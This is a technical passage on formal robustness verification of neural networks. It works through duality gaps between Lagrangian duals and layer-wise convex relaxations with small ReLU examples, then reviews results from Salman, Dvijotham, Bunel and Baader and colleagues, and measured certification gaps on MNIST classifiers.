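Suppose λ is fixed and μ can be chosen for this neuron alone. If λ ≤ 0, any μ between λ and 0 makes the contribution zero, which is its maximum. If λ > 0, raising μ lowers the value at l, while lowering μ lowers the value at u. The best choice is μ = λu/(u − l), where the two values are equal and the neuron contributes −λ|l|u/(u − l). In the last hidden layer λ = −c, so an unstable neuron's best contribution is negative exactly when its activation lowers the margin. With λ = 1 and a range of [−1, 1], that contribution is −1/2.

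For the sigmoid σ, the minimum may also lie inside the range, where the derivative of μz − λσ(z) vanishes. Since σ′ = σ(1 − σ) never exceeds 1/4, this can happen only if μ/λ is positive and at most 1/4. The candidates are then the points where

σ(z) = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2,

and it is enough to compare the values there, if they lie in the range, with those at l and u. The hyperbolic tangent works the same way, with candidates z = ±arctanh √(1 − μ/λ). Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several inputs, does not reduce to one variable straight away. Dvijotham and colleagues treat each input in turn as the largest, which leaves a search over one number in each case.

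### A network whose neurons cancel

A network with one input and three hidden neurons has a gap that is easy to trace. It computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1],

with a separate neuron for each ReLU. The pre-activations are z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and z₃ = x, where the subscripts number the neurons, since there is only one hidden layer. The first and third neurons always cancel, so f(x) = ReLU(−x). Taking f itself as the margin, p* = 0, and every x ≥ 0 attains it.

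All three pre-activations range over [−1, 1]. The output weights are c = (1, 1, −1), which gives λ = (−1, −1, 1), and the dual function is

g(μ₁, μ₂, μ₃) = min(−μ₁, 0, μ₁ + 1) + min(−μ₂, 0, μ₂ + 1) + min(−μ₃, 0, μ₃ − 1) − |μ₁ − μ₂ + μ₃|.

The last term comes from the input. Some values are:

- (0, 0, 0) gives 0 + 0 − 1 − 0 = −1
- (0, 0, 1/2) gives 0 + 0 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1
- (−1/4, 1/4, 1/2) gives 0 − 1/4 − 1/2 − 0 = −3/4
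- (−1/2, 0, 1/2) gives 0 + 0 − 1/2 − 0 = −1/2

No multipliers do better than the last set. The third neuron contributes at most the smaller of −μ₃ and μ₃ − 1, and since these two numbers average −1/2, the smaller is never above −1/2. The other terms are never positive. Hence d* = −1/2, and the gap is 1/2. (With the equations written as x − z₁ = 0 and so on, the signs flip and the best multipliers are (1/2, 0, −1/2).)

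Deleting the two neurons that cancel leaves a single neuron, ReLU(−x), and does not change the network's output at any input. The smaller network's dual function at μ = 0 is the minimum of ReLU(z), which is 0, so it has no duality gap.

### The same bound from a convex relaxation

The convex hull of a ReLU's graph over [l, u], with l < 0 < u, is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

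y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle relaxation, which Ehlers proposed in 2017, replaces every unstable ReLU with these inequalities and so turns certification over a box into a linear program. At z = 0, its upper edge lies |l|u/(u − l) above the true activation. This distance equals a neuron's unavoidable penalty in the dual when λ = 1.

In the three-neuron network, the relaxed margin is lowest when y₁ and y₂ lie on their lower edges and y₃ on its upper edge. It is then

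max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − (x + 1)/2 = |x| − (x + 1)/2,

and its minimum is −1/2, at x = 0. All three pre-activations are zero at this point, but the relaxation allows y₁ = 0 and y₃ = 1/2 although the two neurons receive the same input. In the language of averages, the third neuron mixes z = −1 and z = 1 in equal parts, while the first stays at z = 0. Both average to zero, so the layer equations hold on average.

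Dvijotham and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks their dual is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's linear program. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, extended the result to other activations, including the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent, step functions, polynomials and max pooling over non-overlapping windows. They showed that the dual value d* of the original non-convex problem equals both the minimum of the layer-wise relaxation and the dual value of that relaxation.

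The central step is to minimise μz − λy over the graph y = h(z) of a single neuron's activation. Because this expression is linear in (z, y), its minimum over the graph is also its minimum over the graph's convex hull. The hull lies between the activation's convex envelope below and its concave envelope above. The minimum is on the upper boundary if λ is positive and on the lower boundary if λ is negative.

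The dual of the relaxation has two non-negative multipliers per neuron, one for each boundary, while the original dual has a single λ of either sign. Subtracting the smaller multiplier from both makes at least one of them zero and leaves their difference, which corresponds to λ, unchanged. This cannot lower the bound, because the upper boundary is never below the lower one. After this step, the two dual functions agree for every choice of multipliers, so their maxima are equal.

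It remains to show that the relaxation has no duality gap of its own. Because the relaxation is convex, a gap could arise only if its value function jumped at zero. Slater's condition would rule that out, but it can fail here. For example, a verifier might compute the range [−1, 1] for a neuron whose pre-activation is always −1. At z = −1 the two boundaries of the triangle meet, so no y lies strictly between them. Salman and colleagues instead perturb all the constraints and follow the effect through the layers. If the boundary functions have bounded slopes, the minimum can fall by at most a constant times the size of the perturbation, so the value function cannot jump downwards.

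### Three premises

The proof depends on three properties of the formulation.

First, each multiplier acts linearly on an equation for a single neuron, so the Lagrangian is linear in z and y = h(z). It therefore has the same minimum over the graph of h as over the graph's convex hull. Terms such as y² or yz would break this equality, as the term from the redundant constraint z² = 0 did when it closed the gap in the one-variable example.

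The second property is that activations act separately on their inputs. Salman and colleagues call a layer non-interactive if no two of its outputs depend on the same pre-activation. The Lagrangian is then a sum of one term per output, and the graph of each activation can be replaced by its own convex hull. ReLU layers, sigmoid layers and max pooling over disjoint windows are all non-interactive. If two pooling windows overlap, their outputs share an input, and the convex hull of the pair can be smaller than the set defined by the two separate hulls.

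The third is that the pre-activations of a layer range over a box. Each can then take any value in its interval regardless of the others, so the minimum of the sum is the sum of the minima. In the three-neuron network, the pre-activations lie on the segment of points (x, −x, x), but the inner minimisation runs over the whole cube [−1, 1]³. Only the multipliers couple the coordinates. Minimising over the segment would give the exact answer, 0, but that means solving the original certification problem.

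Dropping any one of these premises can make the bound tighter, at a higher price per evaluation.

### Why dualising the exact network gains nothing

This result can seem wrong because the Lagrangian of the original problem contains the true activation h, whereas the relaxation replaces h with a larger set. Salman and colleagues remark that the dual of the original problem would seem to be strictly better.

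For fixed multipliers, evaluating the dual function means minimising a linear function of (z, y) over each graph, and the minimum is the same over the graph as over its convex hull. The original problem excludes the relaxed solution y₁ = 0, y₃ = 1/2 of the three-neuron network, but this does not raise the dual bound above −1/2. A higher bound would require multipliers that make the Lagrangian exceed −1/2 everywhere in the set over which it is minimised. The third neuron is exactly on its graph at z₃ = −1 and z₃ = 1, and with everything else at zero, the Lagrangian averages −1/2 over these two points for any choice of multipliers, so it cannot exceed −1/2 at both.

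Dualising the original problem is still convenient when the activation is curved. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) describes the upper boundary of the hull for a sigmoid, which may consist of a straight segment from (l, σ(l)) to a point where it touches the curve, followed by the curve. The touching point has no simple formula, so Bunel and colleagues find it by Newton's method or binary search. Evaluating Dvijotham's dual requires only the stationary points given above, not this boundary. Salman and colleagues recommend the dual of the original problem for such activations for this reason, and because it has the anytime property, which the relaxation lacks. Stopping early while minimising the relaxation leaves a value above its minimum, which may not be a lower bound on p*. For ReLU networks, ordinary linear-programming software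 can solve either the relaxation or the dual.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues call the common value a convex relaxation barrier, because it limits every method that relaxes activations one layer at a time, whether it works on the relaxation or on its dual. The result is narrower than the name suggests, because their relaxation is the best possible for each layer taken separately but is not the convex hull of all the values the network's neurons can jointly take. In the three-neuron network, every point in that hull satisfies y₁ = y₃, and the minimum over the hull is 0. Salman and colleagues also measured how much the barrier matters on trained networks.

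The barrier depends on the pre-activation bounds. If a verifier used [−2, 2] for all three neurons instead of [−1, 1], the upper edge of the third triangle would become (z + 2)/2, and d* would fall from −1/2 to −1. Tighter bounds raise d*, but here [−1, 1] is already exact, so better bounds cannot reduce the gap of 1/2.

In a deep network, the bounds l and u on each neuron's pre-activation come from smaller certification problems, in which that pre-activation replaces the margin. Each neuron needs one problem for l and one for u, and loose bounds in an early layer loosen the bounds in all later layers. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, note that these computations can easily take most of the time. Verifiers therefore typically use a fast method for the hidden layers and a tighter one only for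 the final margin.

Adding 1/4 to the output of the three-neuron network makes the margin ReLU(−x) + 1/4. Its minimum is 1/4, so the input is robust. The dual value rises only to −1/4, so no choice of multipliers in this dual can certify the network.

### Bounds from a single backward pass

The fastest dual methods do not search for the best multipliers. They start with λₙ = −c and work back towards the input, giving each unstable ReLU the μ that is best for its own term:

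- if λ > 0, μ = λu/(u − l)
- if λ ≤ 0, μ = αλ for some α between 0 and 1.

A neuron that is always on gets μ = λ, and one that is always off gets μ = 0. Multiplying μ by the transposed weight matrix gives λ for the layer below. At the end, the bound is

c₀ − Σₖ bₖ·μₖ + min over y₀ of −(W₁ᵀμ₁)·y₀ − Σ λ|l|u/(u − l),

where the last sum covers the unstable neurons with λ > 0. The same calculation has a geometric reading. It replaces each unstable ReLU with the upper edge of its triangle where a high activation lowers the margin and with a line αz below the ReLU elsewhere. The result is a linear function of the input that nowhere exceeds the margin.

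Several methods developed from different starting points are versions of this pass. Salman and colleagues show that it reproduces Wong and Kolter's 2018 algorithm, in which α is free. Setting α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper edge, gives Fast-Lin. CROWN, which also handles other activations, chooses α separately for each neuron to keep the line close to the ReLU. DeepZ and DeepPoly, which come from program analysis research, have the same precision as Fast-Lin and CROWN respectively. De Palma and colleagues describe all these methods as evaluating a dual function once, at a point that is generally not optimal.

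How much is lost depends on the slopes. In the small network with two inputs, both neurons lower the margin, so there are no slopes to choose. The pass gives μ = 1/2 for both neurons and reaches d* = −0.5 at once. In the three-neuron network without the added constant, the first two neurons have free slopes α₁ and α₂. The multipliers are (−α₁, −α₂, 1/2), and the bound is

−1/2 − |α₁ − α₂ − 1/2|.

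Any rule that sets α from l and u alone gives the first two neurons the same slope, because both have the range [−1, 1]. The bound is then −1, no better than interval arithmetic. Slopes of 1/2 and 0 give a bound of −1/2, which equals d*. Lines that fit each ReLU well on its own can therefore give a loose bound for the whole network.

Optimising the slopes removes this loss when there is one hidden layer. The bound for fixed slopes is the minimum over the input of a function that is linear in the input and linear in the slopes, so the order of maximising over slopes and minimising over inputs does not matter. For a fixed input, the best slope makes αz equal to max(0, z), the lower boundary of the triangle. Optimised slopes therefore give exactly the minimum of the triangle relaxation.

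With more layers, the bound from optimised slopes can be lower than d*. Suppose a second hidden layer contains one neuron with pre-activation f(x) + 1, where f is the three-neuron function, and the margin is this neuron's activation. The pre-activation's true range is [1, 2], and we assume a verifier has found these limits by another method. With every μ at zero, the dual function is the minimum of ReLU(z) over [1, 2], which is 1, the exact answer. The backward pass replaces the neuron with the identity and makes no further use of its range. Even the best slopes only bound f below by −1/2, so they give a margin bound of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

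Searching for slopes is also harder in deep networks, because slopes from different layers are multiplied together. Dvijotham et al. point out that Wong and Kolter's formulation therefore turns a convex problem into a non-convex one. The dual in Dvijotham et al. keeps μ and λ as free variables and stays convex.

### Solvers that converge to the dual value

Dvijotham and colleagues improve the multipliers by supergradient ascent, which extends gradient ascent to concave functions with kinks. At each step, the solver finds the point that minimises the Lagrangian, computes how far that point is from satisfying each equation, and changes the equation's multiplier in proportion. With suitable step sizes, the bound converges to d*. But the method treats μ and λ as separate variables, so at most steps λ is not optimal for the current μ.

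Lagrangian decomposition avoids this. Bunel and colleagues start from the layer-wise relaxation and divide its constraints into blocks. The first block contains the input set and the first linear layer, and each later block contains one layer of activations and the next linear layer. Every hidden pre-activation appears in two neighbouring blocks, so Bunel and colleagues give each block its own copy and require the two copies to be equal. They assign multipliers only to these equalities.

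Each block keeps the constraint linking the activations to the next layer's pre-activations, and for ReLUs the minimum again lies at one of the three corners of each triangle. The resulting dual function is the g(μ) derived above, with λ already optimised. Bunel and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks at the same μ, their bound is at least as high as that of Dvijotham and colleagues for any λ. Both bounds equal d* at convergence, so the only gain from decomposition is faster convergence.

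They offer two solvers, supergradient ascent on μ and a proximal method. Supergradient ascent moves each multiplier according to the difference between the two copies of its pre-activation. The proximal method adds a quadratic penalty on differences between the copies, which makes each subproblem strongly convex and lets the solver compute its step sizes in closed form.

Bunel and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They used a convolutional network trained against attacks of size 8/255 and computed bounds for perturbations of 12/255. Wong and Kolter's single pass was the fastest method and gave the loosest bounds. The commercial solver Gurobi found the exact optimum of the relaxation but took far longer, although it ran on four processor cores while the dual methods used a graphics card.

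The iterative methods lay between these extremes. When iteration counts were set to match average running times, supergradient ascent on the decomposition gave consistently better bounds than supergradient ascent on the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, and the proximal method did better still on average. Taking μ from a finished run of the older method and resetting λ to its best value also helped, but less than optimising the decomposition directly. Stopping Gurobi early made its bounds much worse without saving a comparable amount of time, because each of its iterations is slow.

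## How activation, width and depth affect the gap

The size of the duality gap depends on how far each activation lies from the boundary of its convex hull, and on how the rest of the network combines these distances. They can cancel out across a layer, add up over thousands of neurons, or grow from one layer to the next.

### The distance at a single neuron

For an unstable ReLU with range [l, u], the upper edge of the triangle is a chord, and its largest distance from the graph, at z = 0, is

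−lu/(u − l).

This distance is at most w/4, where w = u − l is the width of the range, and it reaches this maximum when the range is centred on zero. It is smaller when the range only just crosses zero. For example, it is 0.05 on [−0.1, 0.1] but 0.018 on [−0.02, 0.18]. The distance matters only where a high activation lowers the margin, because the relaxation uses the chord only there.

For a smooth activation h, suppose the second derivative stays between −M and M. The function

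q(z) = h(z) − (M/2)(z − l)(u − z)

is convex, since its second derivative is h″ + M, and it never exceeds h on the range. The convex envelope of h is the largest convex function below h, so it lies between q and h. The subtracted term is largest in the middle of the range, where it equals Mw²/8, so the envelope is at most that far from h. The same argument turned upside down covers the upper boundary. M is about 0.77 for the hyperbolic tangent and 0.096 for the sigmoid.

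Step functions and max pooling also fit this scheme. A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0 has an upper boundary that rises from (l, 0) to (0, 1). Just to the left of zero, the boundary is almost 1 above the function, however narrow the range. For the maximum of k inputs, each ranging over [0, w], the upper boundary is the smaller of w and the sum of the inputs. If every input equals w/k, the maximum is w/k and the boundary is at w, so the distance between them is w(1 − 1/k). Salman and colleagues point out that the constraints Ehlers proposed for max pooling are looser than the hull. His upper limit in this case is the sum of the inputs, without the cap at w.

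| Activation | Largest distance to the hull's boundary | Limit at w = 0.2 | Effect of halving w |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | at most w/4 | 0.05 | limit halves |
| Hyperbolic tangent | at most 0.77w²/8 | 0.004 | limit falls to a quarter |
| Sigmoid | at most 0.096w²/8 | 0.0005 | limit falls to a quarter |
| Maximum of two inputs | w/2 | 0.1 | distance halves |
| Step, if the range contains 0 | 1 | 1 | none |

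For the hyperbolic tangent, the distance is close to 0.004 near z = ±0.66, where the curve bends most. It is only about 0.0002 on a range centred on z = 0, where the curvature is zero.

In the first layer, a neuron's range has width 2ε‖Wᵢ‖₁ under an l-infinity perturbation of size ε, where Wᵢ is the neuron's row of weights. The bound on the distance is therefore proportional to ε for a ReLU and to ε² for a smooth activation. For one hidden layer of smooth neurons and an l2 ball, the trust-region method of Dvijotham and colleagues has a smaller error, of order ε³, because it keeps the quadratic terms that a convex hull discards.

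This comparison favours smooth activations only near the ReLU's kink. Let a be a ReLU's pre-activation at the original input and r = ε‖Wᵢ‖₁ the half-width of its range. The distance is zero when r ≤ |a|, because the neuron is then stable, and (r² − a²)/(2r) when r > |a|. A ReLU with a = 0.15 and r = 0.1 therefore adds nothing to the gap. A hyperbolic tangent with the same range lies up to 0.0014 above its lower boundary, which can add to the gap if a lower activation reduces the margin.

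### The gap of a network with one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, these distances determine the gap exactly. Let the margin be c₀ + Σ cᵢh(zᵢ), where each zᵢ is a linear function of the input x. For a given x, measure how far each h(zᵢ) lies from the boundary that the relaxation uses, which is the lower one if cᵢ is positive and the upper one if cᵢ is negative. Multiply each distance by |cᵢ| and call the sum D(x). The relaxed margin at x is then margin(x) − D(x), and its minimum over the perturbation set is d*. Subtracting this from p* gives

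gap = max over x of [D(x) − (margin(x) − p*)].

The term in round brackets is never negative, so the gap is at most the largest value of D(x). That in turn is at most Σ |cᵢ|δᵢ, where δᵢ is the largest distance for neuron i. This is the sum of non-convexities that bounds the gap of a separable problem. For ReLUs, only unstable neurons with negative output weights count:

gap ≤ Σ |cᵢ| · |lᵢ|uᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

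The gap equals this bound if a single input maximises the distance at every one of these neurons and also minimises the margin. This happens for the three-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], whose gap is 1/2. Only its third neuron has a negative weight, and that neuron's distance reaches its maximum of 1/2 at x = 0, where f is at its minimum.

In the two-input network, the bound is 2 but the gap is only 1. The only input where both neurons reach their largest distance is (0, 0), and the margin there is 2 above its minimum.

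### When errors add up with width

Suppose a network has k inputs, applies a separate copy of the three-neuron network to each, and adds the results. Its true minimum is still 0. Each copy can reach its own worst case independently, so the gap is k/2.

In a network with a single input, extra neurons may not widen the gap. If every output weight is negative, the margin is a concave function of x, and the relaxation replaces each neuron's term with a chord between the same two endpoints. The sum of these chords is the chord of the sum. Its minimum lies at an endpoint, where it meets the true margin, so there is no gap whatever the number of neurons. If every output weight is positive, the margin is convex and the relaxation uses the ReLUs themselves, so again there is no gap. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general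 version: for convex functions of one variable, the sum of the convex hulls is the convex hull of the sum. The three-neuron network has a gap because its output weights have mixed signs, and the hulls of its first and third terms do not cancel even though the terms themselves do.

Real networks normally have mixed signs, and width can then have a severe effect on the gap. Suppose a network has n hidden neurons with random weights, a fixed number of inputs, and output weights of size 1/√n with random signs. At any given input, most of the margin's terms cancel, so the margin stays of order one as n grows. The distances in D(x) cannot cancel because they are never negative. If a fixed share of the neurons is unstable, D(x) grows like √n, and by the formula above the gap does too. Going from 100 neurons to 10,000 therefore makes the gap roughly ten times larger.

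A smooth neuron's advantage over a ReLU at its kink mostly disappears when the distances are added up over a whole layer. Suppose the pre-activations at the original input spread evenly over a wide interval, with ρ neurons per unit of z, and each neuron has a range of small half-width r and an output weight of −1. Only the ReLUs within r of their kink are unstable, and their largest distances add up to (2/3)ρr². With the hyperbolic tangent, every neuron in the half where the curve bends upwards contributes a little, and the total is about (1/2)ρr². Both totals are proportional to ε². Dvijotham and colleagues found nearly tight bounds for smooth activations at small radii, but they had no ReLU networks for comparison, so their result does not establish that smoothness was the reason.

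### How depth loosens the ranges

In deeper layers, the range [l, u] usually comes from a relaxation as well. To see what this does, let t = f(x) be the output of the three-neuron network, and feed it into one more ReLU so that the margin is

t − ReLU(t).

This equals −ReLU(−t), so a single neuron in a second hidden layer can compute it. Since f(x) = ReLU(−x), the true range of t is [0, 1]. On that range ReLU(t) = t, so the margin is 0 at every input and p* = 0.

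A verifier that relaxes the first block finds only that t lies in [−1/2, 1]. It therefore treats the new ReLU as unstable, although the ReLU is actually linear. Replacing the ReLU with its chord, (2t + 1)/3, gives a relaxed margin of t − (2t + 1)/3 = (t − 1)/3. The minimum of this margin is −1/2, at t = −1/2, a value that t never takes.

The result depends on how the verifier computed the range:

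- interval arithmetic gives t in [−1, 2] and a bound of −5/6
- the triangle relaxation gives t in [−1/2, 1] and a bound of −1/2
- the exact range [0, 1] gives a bound of 0, so the gap closes.

Dvijotham and colleagues propose first using the dual to tighten the interval range, which raises the bound from −5/6 to −1/2. Repeating this step does not help, because −1/2 is the best lower limit on t that this dual can give. Only a stronger method of bounding the hidden neuron would close the gap.

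Salman and colleagues note that this loosening can be a problem for very deep or recurrent networks. How quickly the ranges widen depends on the weights. Consider a block that computes

t + c·ReLU(t) − c·ReLU(t),

with a separate neuron for each ReLU and a constant c > 0. The block returns t unchanged. If t ranges over [−w/2, w/2], the relaxation lets the two ReLUs differ by up to w/4 at t = 0, so the output can be as large as cw/4. For c ≤ 2 this does not exceed w/2, and the relaxed range stays the same however many blocks follow one another. For c = 4 the range doubles with every block. After ten blocks, an input in [−1, 1] has a relaxed output range of [−1024, 1024], although the true range is still [−1, 1].

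Such duplicates are artificial, and a program could easily merge them. But a similar calculation gives a limit for any network whose activations have slopes between −1 and 1. Take a solution of the relaxation and run the real network on the same input. Let eₖ be a vector of limits on how far the relaxed activations in layer k can be from the real ones, and δₖ the vector of largest distances to the hull's boundary in that layer. Then

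eₖ = |Wₖ|eₖ₋₁ + δₖ, with e₀ = 0,

where |Wₖ| contains the absolute values of the weights. The first term carries forward the errors of the previous layer, and the second adds those of the new one. The gap is at most |c|·eₙ, where c is the vector of output weights and n the number of hidden layers. An early error can therefore grow with the product of all later weight matrices, without any of the cancellation between positive and negative weights that happens in the real network. This limit is often far too high. In the example with t − ReLU(t), it is 3/2 + 1/3, or about 1.8, while the gap is 1/2.

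Training can change how architecture affects tightness. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) tested convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers, and others with half to 16 times the width of a standard design. For networks trained with interval bounds, moderate depth and large width worked best. This result concerns interval bounds, not the layer-wise dual, and it does not contradict the √n growth above, which assumes random weights.

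### Which functions can have a network without a gap

Deleting the two neurons that cancel in the three-neuron network removes its gap without changing any output. This suggests looking for a better network for every function. Baader and colleagues studied when one exists. They call an analysis precise if the computed lower and upper bounds equal the true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs, and they ask which continuous piecewise linear functions have some ReLU network with a precise analysis. For functions of one input, the answers are:

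| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | yes | no | no |
| Backward pass with every α = 0, or every α = 1 | yes | yes | left open |
| Triangle relaxation | yes | yes | left open |
| Joint convex hull of a layer | yes | yes | yes |

The "no" for convex functions comes from earlier work by Mirman and colleagues, who proved that no ReLU network for |x| has exact interval bounds. For increasing functions, Baader and colleagues build the network from ramps that rise from 0 to β between two points x₀ and x₁:

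β − ReLU(β − β·ReLU(x − x₀)/(x₁ − x₀)).

Interval arithmetic treats the ramps as independent, but this does not loosen its bounds because every ramp is lowest at the left end of the interval and highest at the right end.

A convex piecewise-linear function can be written as a linear function plus one ReLU with a positive weight at each kink. Each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, provided the linear part changes to match. The triangle relaxation is exact for every choice of directions. Setting every α to 0 replaces each ReLU with zero in the lower bound, so exactness depends on the choice. For example, |x| equals both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and −x + 2ReLU(x). On [−1, 1], the lower bound for the first form gives the correct minimum of 0, but the bound for the second is −x, whose minimum is −1. A function with n linear pieces has n − 1 kinks, and therefore 2ⁿ⁻¹ networks of this kind. The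 tighter relaxation is exact for far more of these networks, even when both relaxations can handle the same functions.

With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function. The maximum of x and y equals y + ReLU(x − y). On the box [0, 1]², x − y lies in [−1, 1], and the upper edge of the triangle gives

max(x, y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2.

At (1, 1) this upper bound is 3/2, but the true maximum is 1, so the gap is 1/2 if the margin is a constant minus max(x, y). Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes this function has a precise triangle analysis, whatever its width or depth.

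The proof uses a small region around a point on the line x = y. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces, so one can choose the region so that every ReLU inside it either never switches or switches exactly on that line. A weighted sum of ReLUs that all switch on the same line can be rewritten as a linear term plus a single multiple of ReLU(x − y), without loosening the relaxation. The same is true of a ReLU applied to such a sum. Applying these steps layer by layer reduces the whole network to a linear function plus one ReLU. The only function of that form that equals the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), and its bound is not precise. The original network's bound therefore cannot be precise either, because the reduction would have preserved that precision.

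The failure occurs even though the exact answer is trivial to compute. The maximum of two numbers never decreases when either grows, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its range. The failure also depends on treating the maximum as a combination of ReLUs. A verifier that handles max pooling as a single activation uses the upper boundary min(1, x + y) on this box and gets the correct value of 1.

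The theorem rules out only networks whose bounds are exact on every box. On [0, 1]² alone, one can append a ReLU that caps the output at 1, and the triangle relaxation then gives the exact range [0, 1]. This cap relies on already knowing the maximum over that box, and it does not help on [0, 1/2]², where the bound is 3/4 and the true maximum is 1/2. The theorem also does not cover approximation. Baader, Mirman and Vechev showed in 2020 that any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain has a ReLU approximation whose interval bounds are correct to within any chosen tolerance on every box. The result also holds for tighter relaxations. So a network for the maximum can have an arbitrarily small gap, but not a gap of zero on every box, and it may have to be very large.

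### The gap relative to the margin

Multiplying all output weights and biases by 10 multiplies p*, d* and the gap by 10 but changes no prediction or certificate. Since ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any a > 0, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a and divide its outgoing weights by a. The neuron's range and its distance from the chord then grow by a factor of a, but the gap stays the same.

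A large gap therefore does not by itself prevent certification. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even relaxing whole layers jointly can leave an error above any given threshold, but their proof scales up the output weights to exceed it. Certification depends on the ratio of the gap to p*, which must be below 1.

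The ratio also determines the radius up to which a certificate is possible. With continuous activations, the gap goes to zero as ε does, and p* approaches the margin at the original input. Every input with only positive margins therefore has some positive radius at which the dual can certify it. If 1/4 is added to the output of the three-neuron network and x ranges over [−ε, ε], the true minimum is 1/4 for every ε, so the input 0 is robust at any radius. The gap is ε/2, so d* = 1/4 − ε/2, and the dual can certify the input only for ε below 1/2.

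## The gap on trained networks and what a failed certificate shows

A dual can certify an input only if the duality gap is smaller than the true minimum margin p*, but for a trained network both numbers are usually unknown. What one can compute is the lowest margin an attack finds and the bound at which a dual solver stops. The difference between them has three parts:

attack value − computed bound = (attack value − p*) + (p* − d*) + (d* − computed bound).

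The attack's shortfall is the margin it found minus the true minimum p*, the duality gap is p* − d*, and the solver's shortfall is d* minus the computed bound. In the small network with two inputs, an attack that starts at (−0.5, 0.2) returns 2.5, and a solver that stops at the multiplier 1/4 returns −1. The difference of 3.5 is the sum of an attack shortfall of 2, a duality gap of 1 and a solver shortfall of 0.5. A stronger attack and a longer solver run would remove 2.5 of this difference, but removing the remaining 1 requires a different formulation.

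### Separating the three parts

An exact solver computes p* and so separates the attack's shortfall from the rest. For ReLU networks, the usual choice is a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the constraints force y = 0, and if a = 1, they force y = z. Allowing any a between 0 and 1 recovers the triangle relaxation, because the highest y is u(z − l)/(u − l), at a = (z − l)/(u − l). Given enough time, a mixed-integer solver finds a counterexample or a certificate for every input, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) notes. In practice, the solver has a time limit, so some inputs remain undecided.

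Solving the layer-wise relaxation to optimality gives d*, which separates the duality gap from the solver's shortfall. But d* also depends on the pre-activation bounds, so the loss from loose bounds can be mistaken for either. In the deeper example with margin t − ReLU(t), a verifier gets −5/6 if it uses the interval range of t, but −1/2 if it uses the range from the triangle relaxation. The looser range causes this loss of 1/3, even though the verifier solves its relaxation exactly.

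Salman and colleagues compared three methods that differ in how much they optimise:

- The greedy dual uses Wong and Kolter's single backward pass for the hidden ranges and for the final margin.
- An intermediate method keeps those hidden ranges but solves the final linear program exactly.
- The optimal relaxation also solves two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for each end of its range.

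The difference between the greedy and intermediate results is how far the solver falls short on the final problem. The difference between the intermediate and optimal results comes from loose ranges. Even the optimal method's ranges can be somewhat loose, since it computes them with the same relaxation.

### Measurements on small image classifiers

The optimal relaxation takes a lot of computation because it needs so many linear programs. Salman and colleagues ran around 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 years of processor time. They used ReLU networks trained normally, on adversarial examples found by PGD, or on Wong and Kolter's dual bound. They ran the mixed-integer solver for an exact answer, with a limit of one hour.

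Their first experiment measured robust error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which an adversarial example exists within the radius. The results below, in percent, are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons under l-infinity perturbations.

| Training | Radius | Attack: at least | Exact solver | Optimal relaxation: at most | Greedy dual: at most |
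|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37 | 53.37 to 94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |
| PGD | 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18 to 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| Dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| Dual bound | 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

For the PGD-trained network at radius 0.1, the bounds on robust error from the attack and the greedy dual differ by 55.48 percentage points. The optimal relaxation removes 9.75 of these, which were due to poor multipliers and loose ranges. At least 27.22 points come from the duality gap, since the exact solver proved that the robust error is no higher than 34.37%. The remaining 18.51 points could come from the gap or the attack, because the solver ran out of time on most of the relevant images. The split is clearer for the network trained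 with radius 0.03, where the gap accounts for between 4.26 and 5.86 of the 9.23 points and the attack for at most 1.61.

These numbers count images and do not measure the size of the gap in the margin. An image counts towards the gap only if d* is zero or less while p* is positive, so a large gap on an image with a still larger margin does not show up.

On the network trained on the dual bound with radius 0.1, the exact solver finished every image. The total difference is only 4.93 points, and the gap accounts for 2.79 of them. At radius 0.3, the gap is 0.32 points and the greedy method's shortfall is 6.68, so better multipliers and ranges would have removed nearly all of the certifier's excess error. This is an exception to Salman and colleagues' general finding that the optimal relaxation improves little on the greedy dual, but it has limited practical use because this network misclassifies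 39.22% of the images even without an attack.

### How the gap shrinks certified radii

Certificates often state a radius instead of an error rate. As the perturbation set grows, p* falls and the gap usually widens, so d* reaches zero first. For the small network with l-infinity radius ε,

p* = 2.5 − 2ε and d* = 2.5 − 3ε.

The network is robust at the input (0, 0) for every radius below 1.25, but this dual can certify it only for radii below 0.83. The gap shrinks the certified radius by a factor of 1.5.

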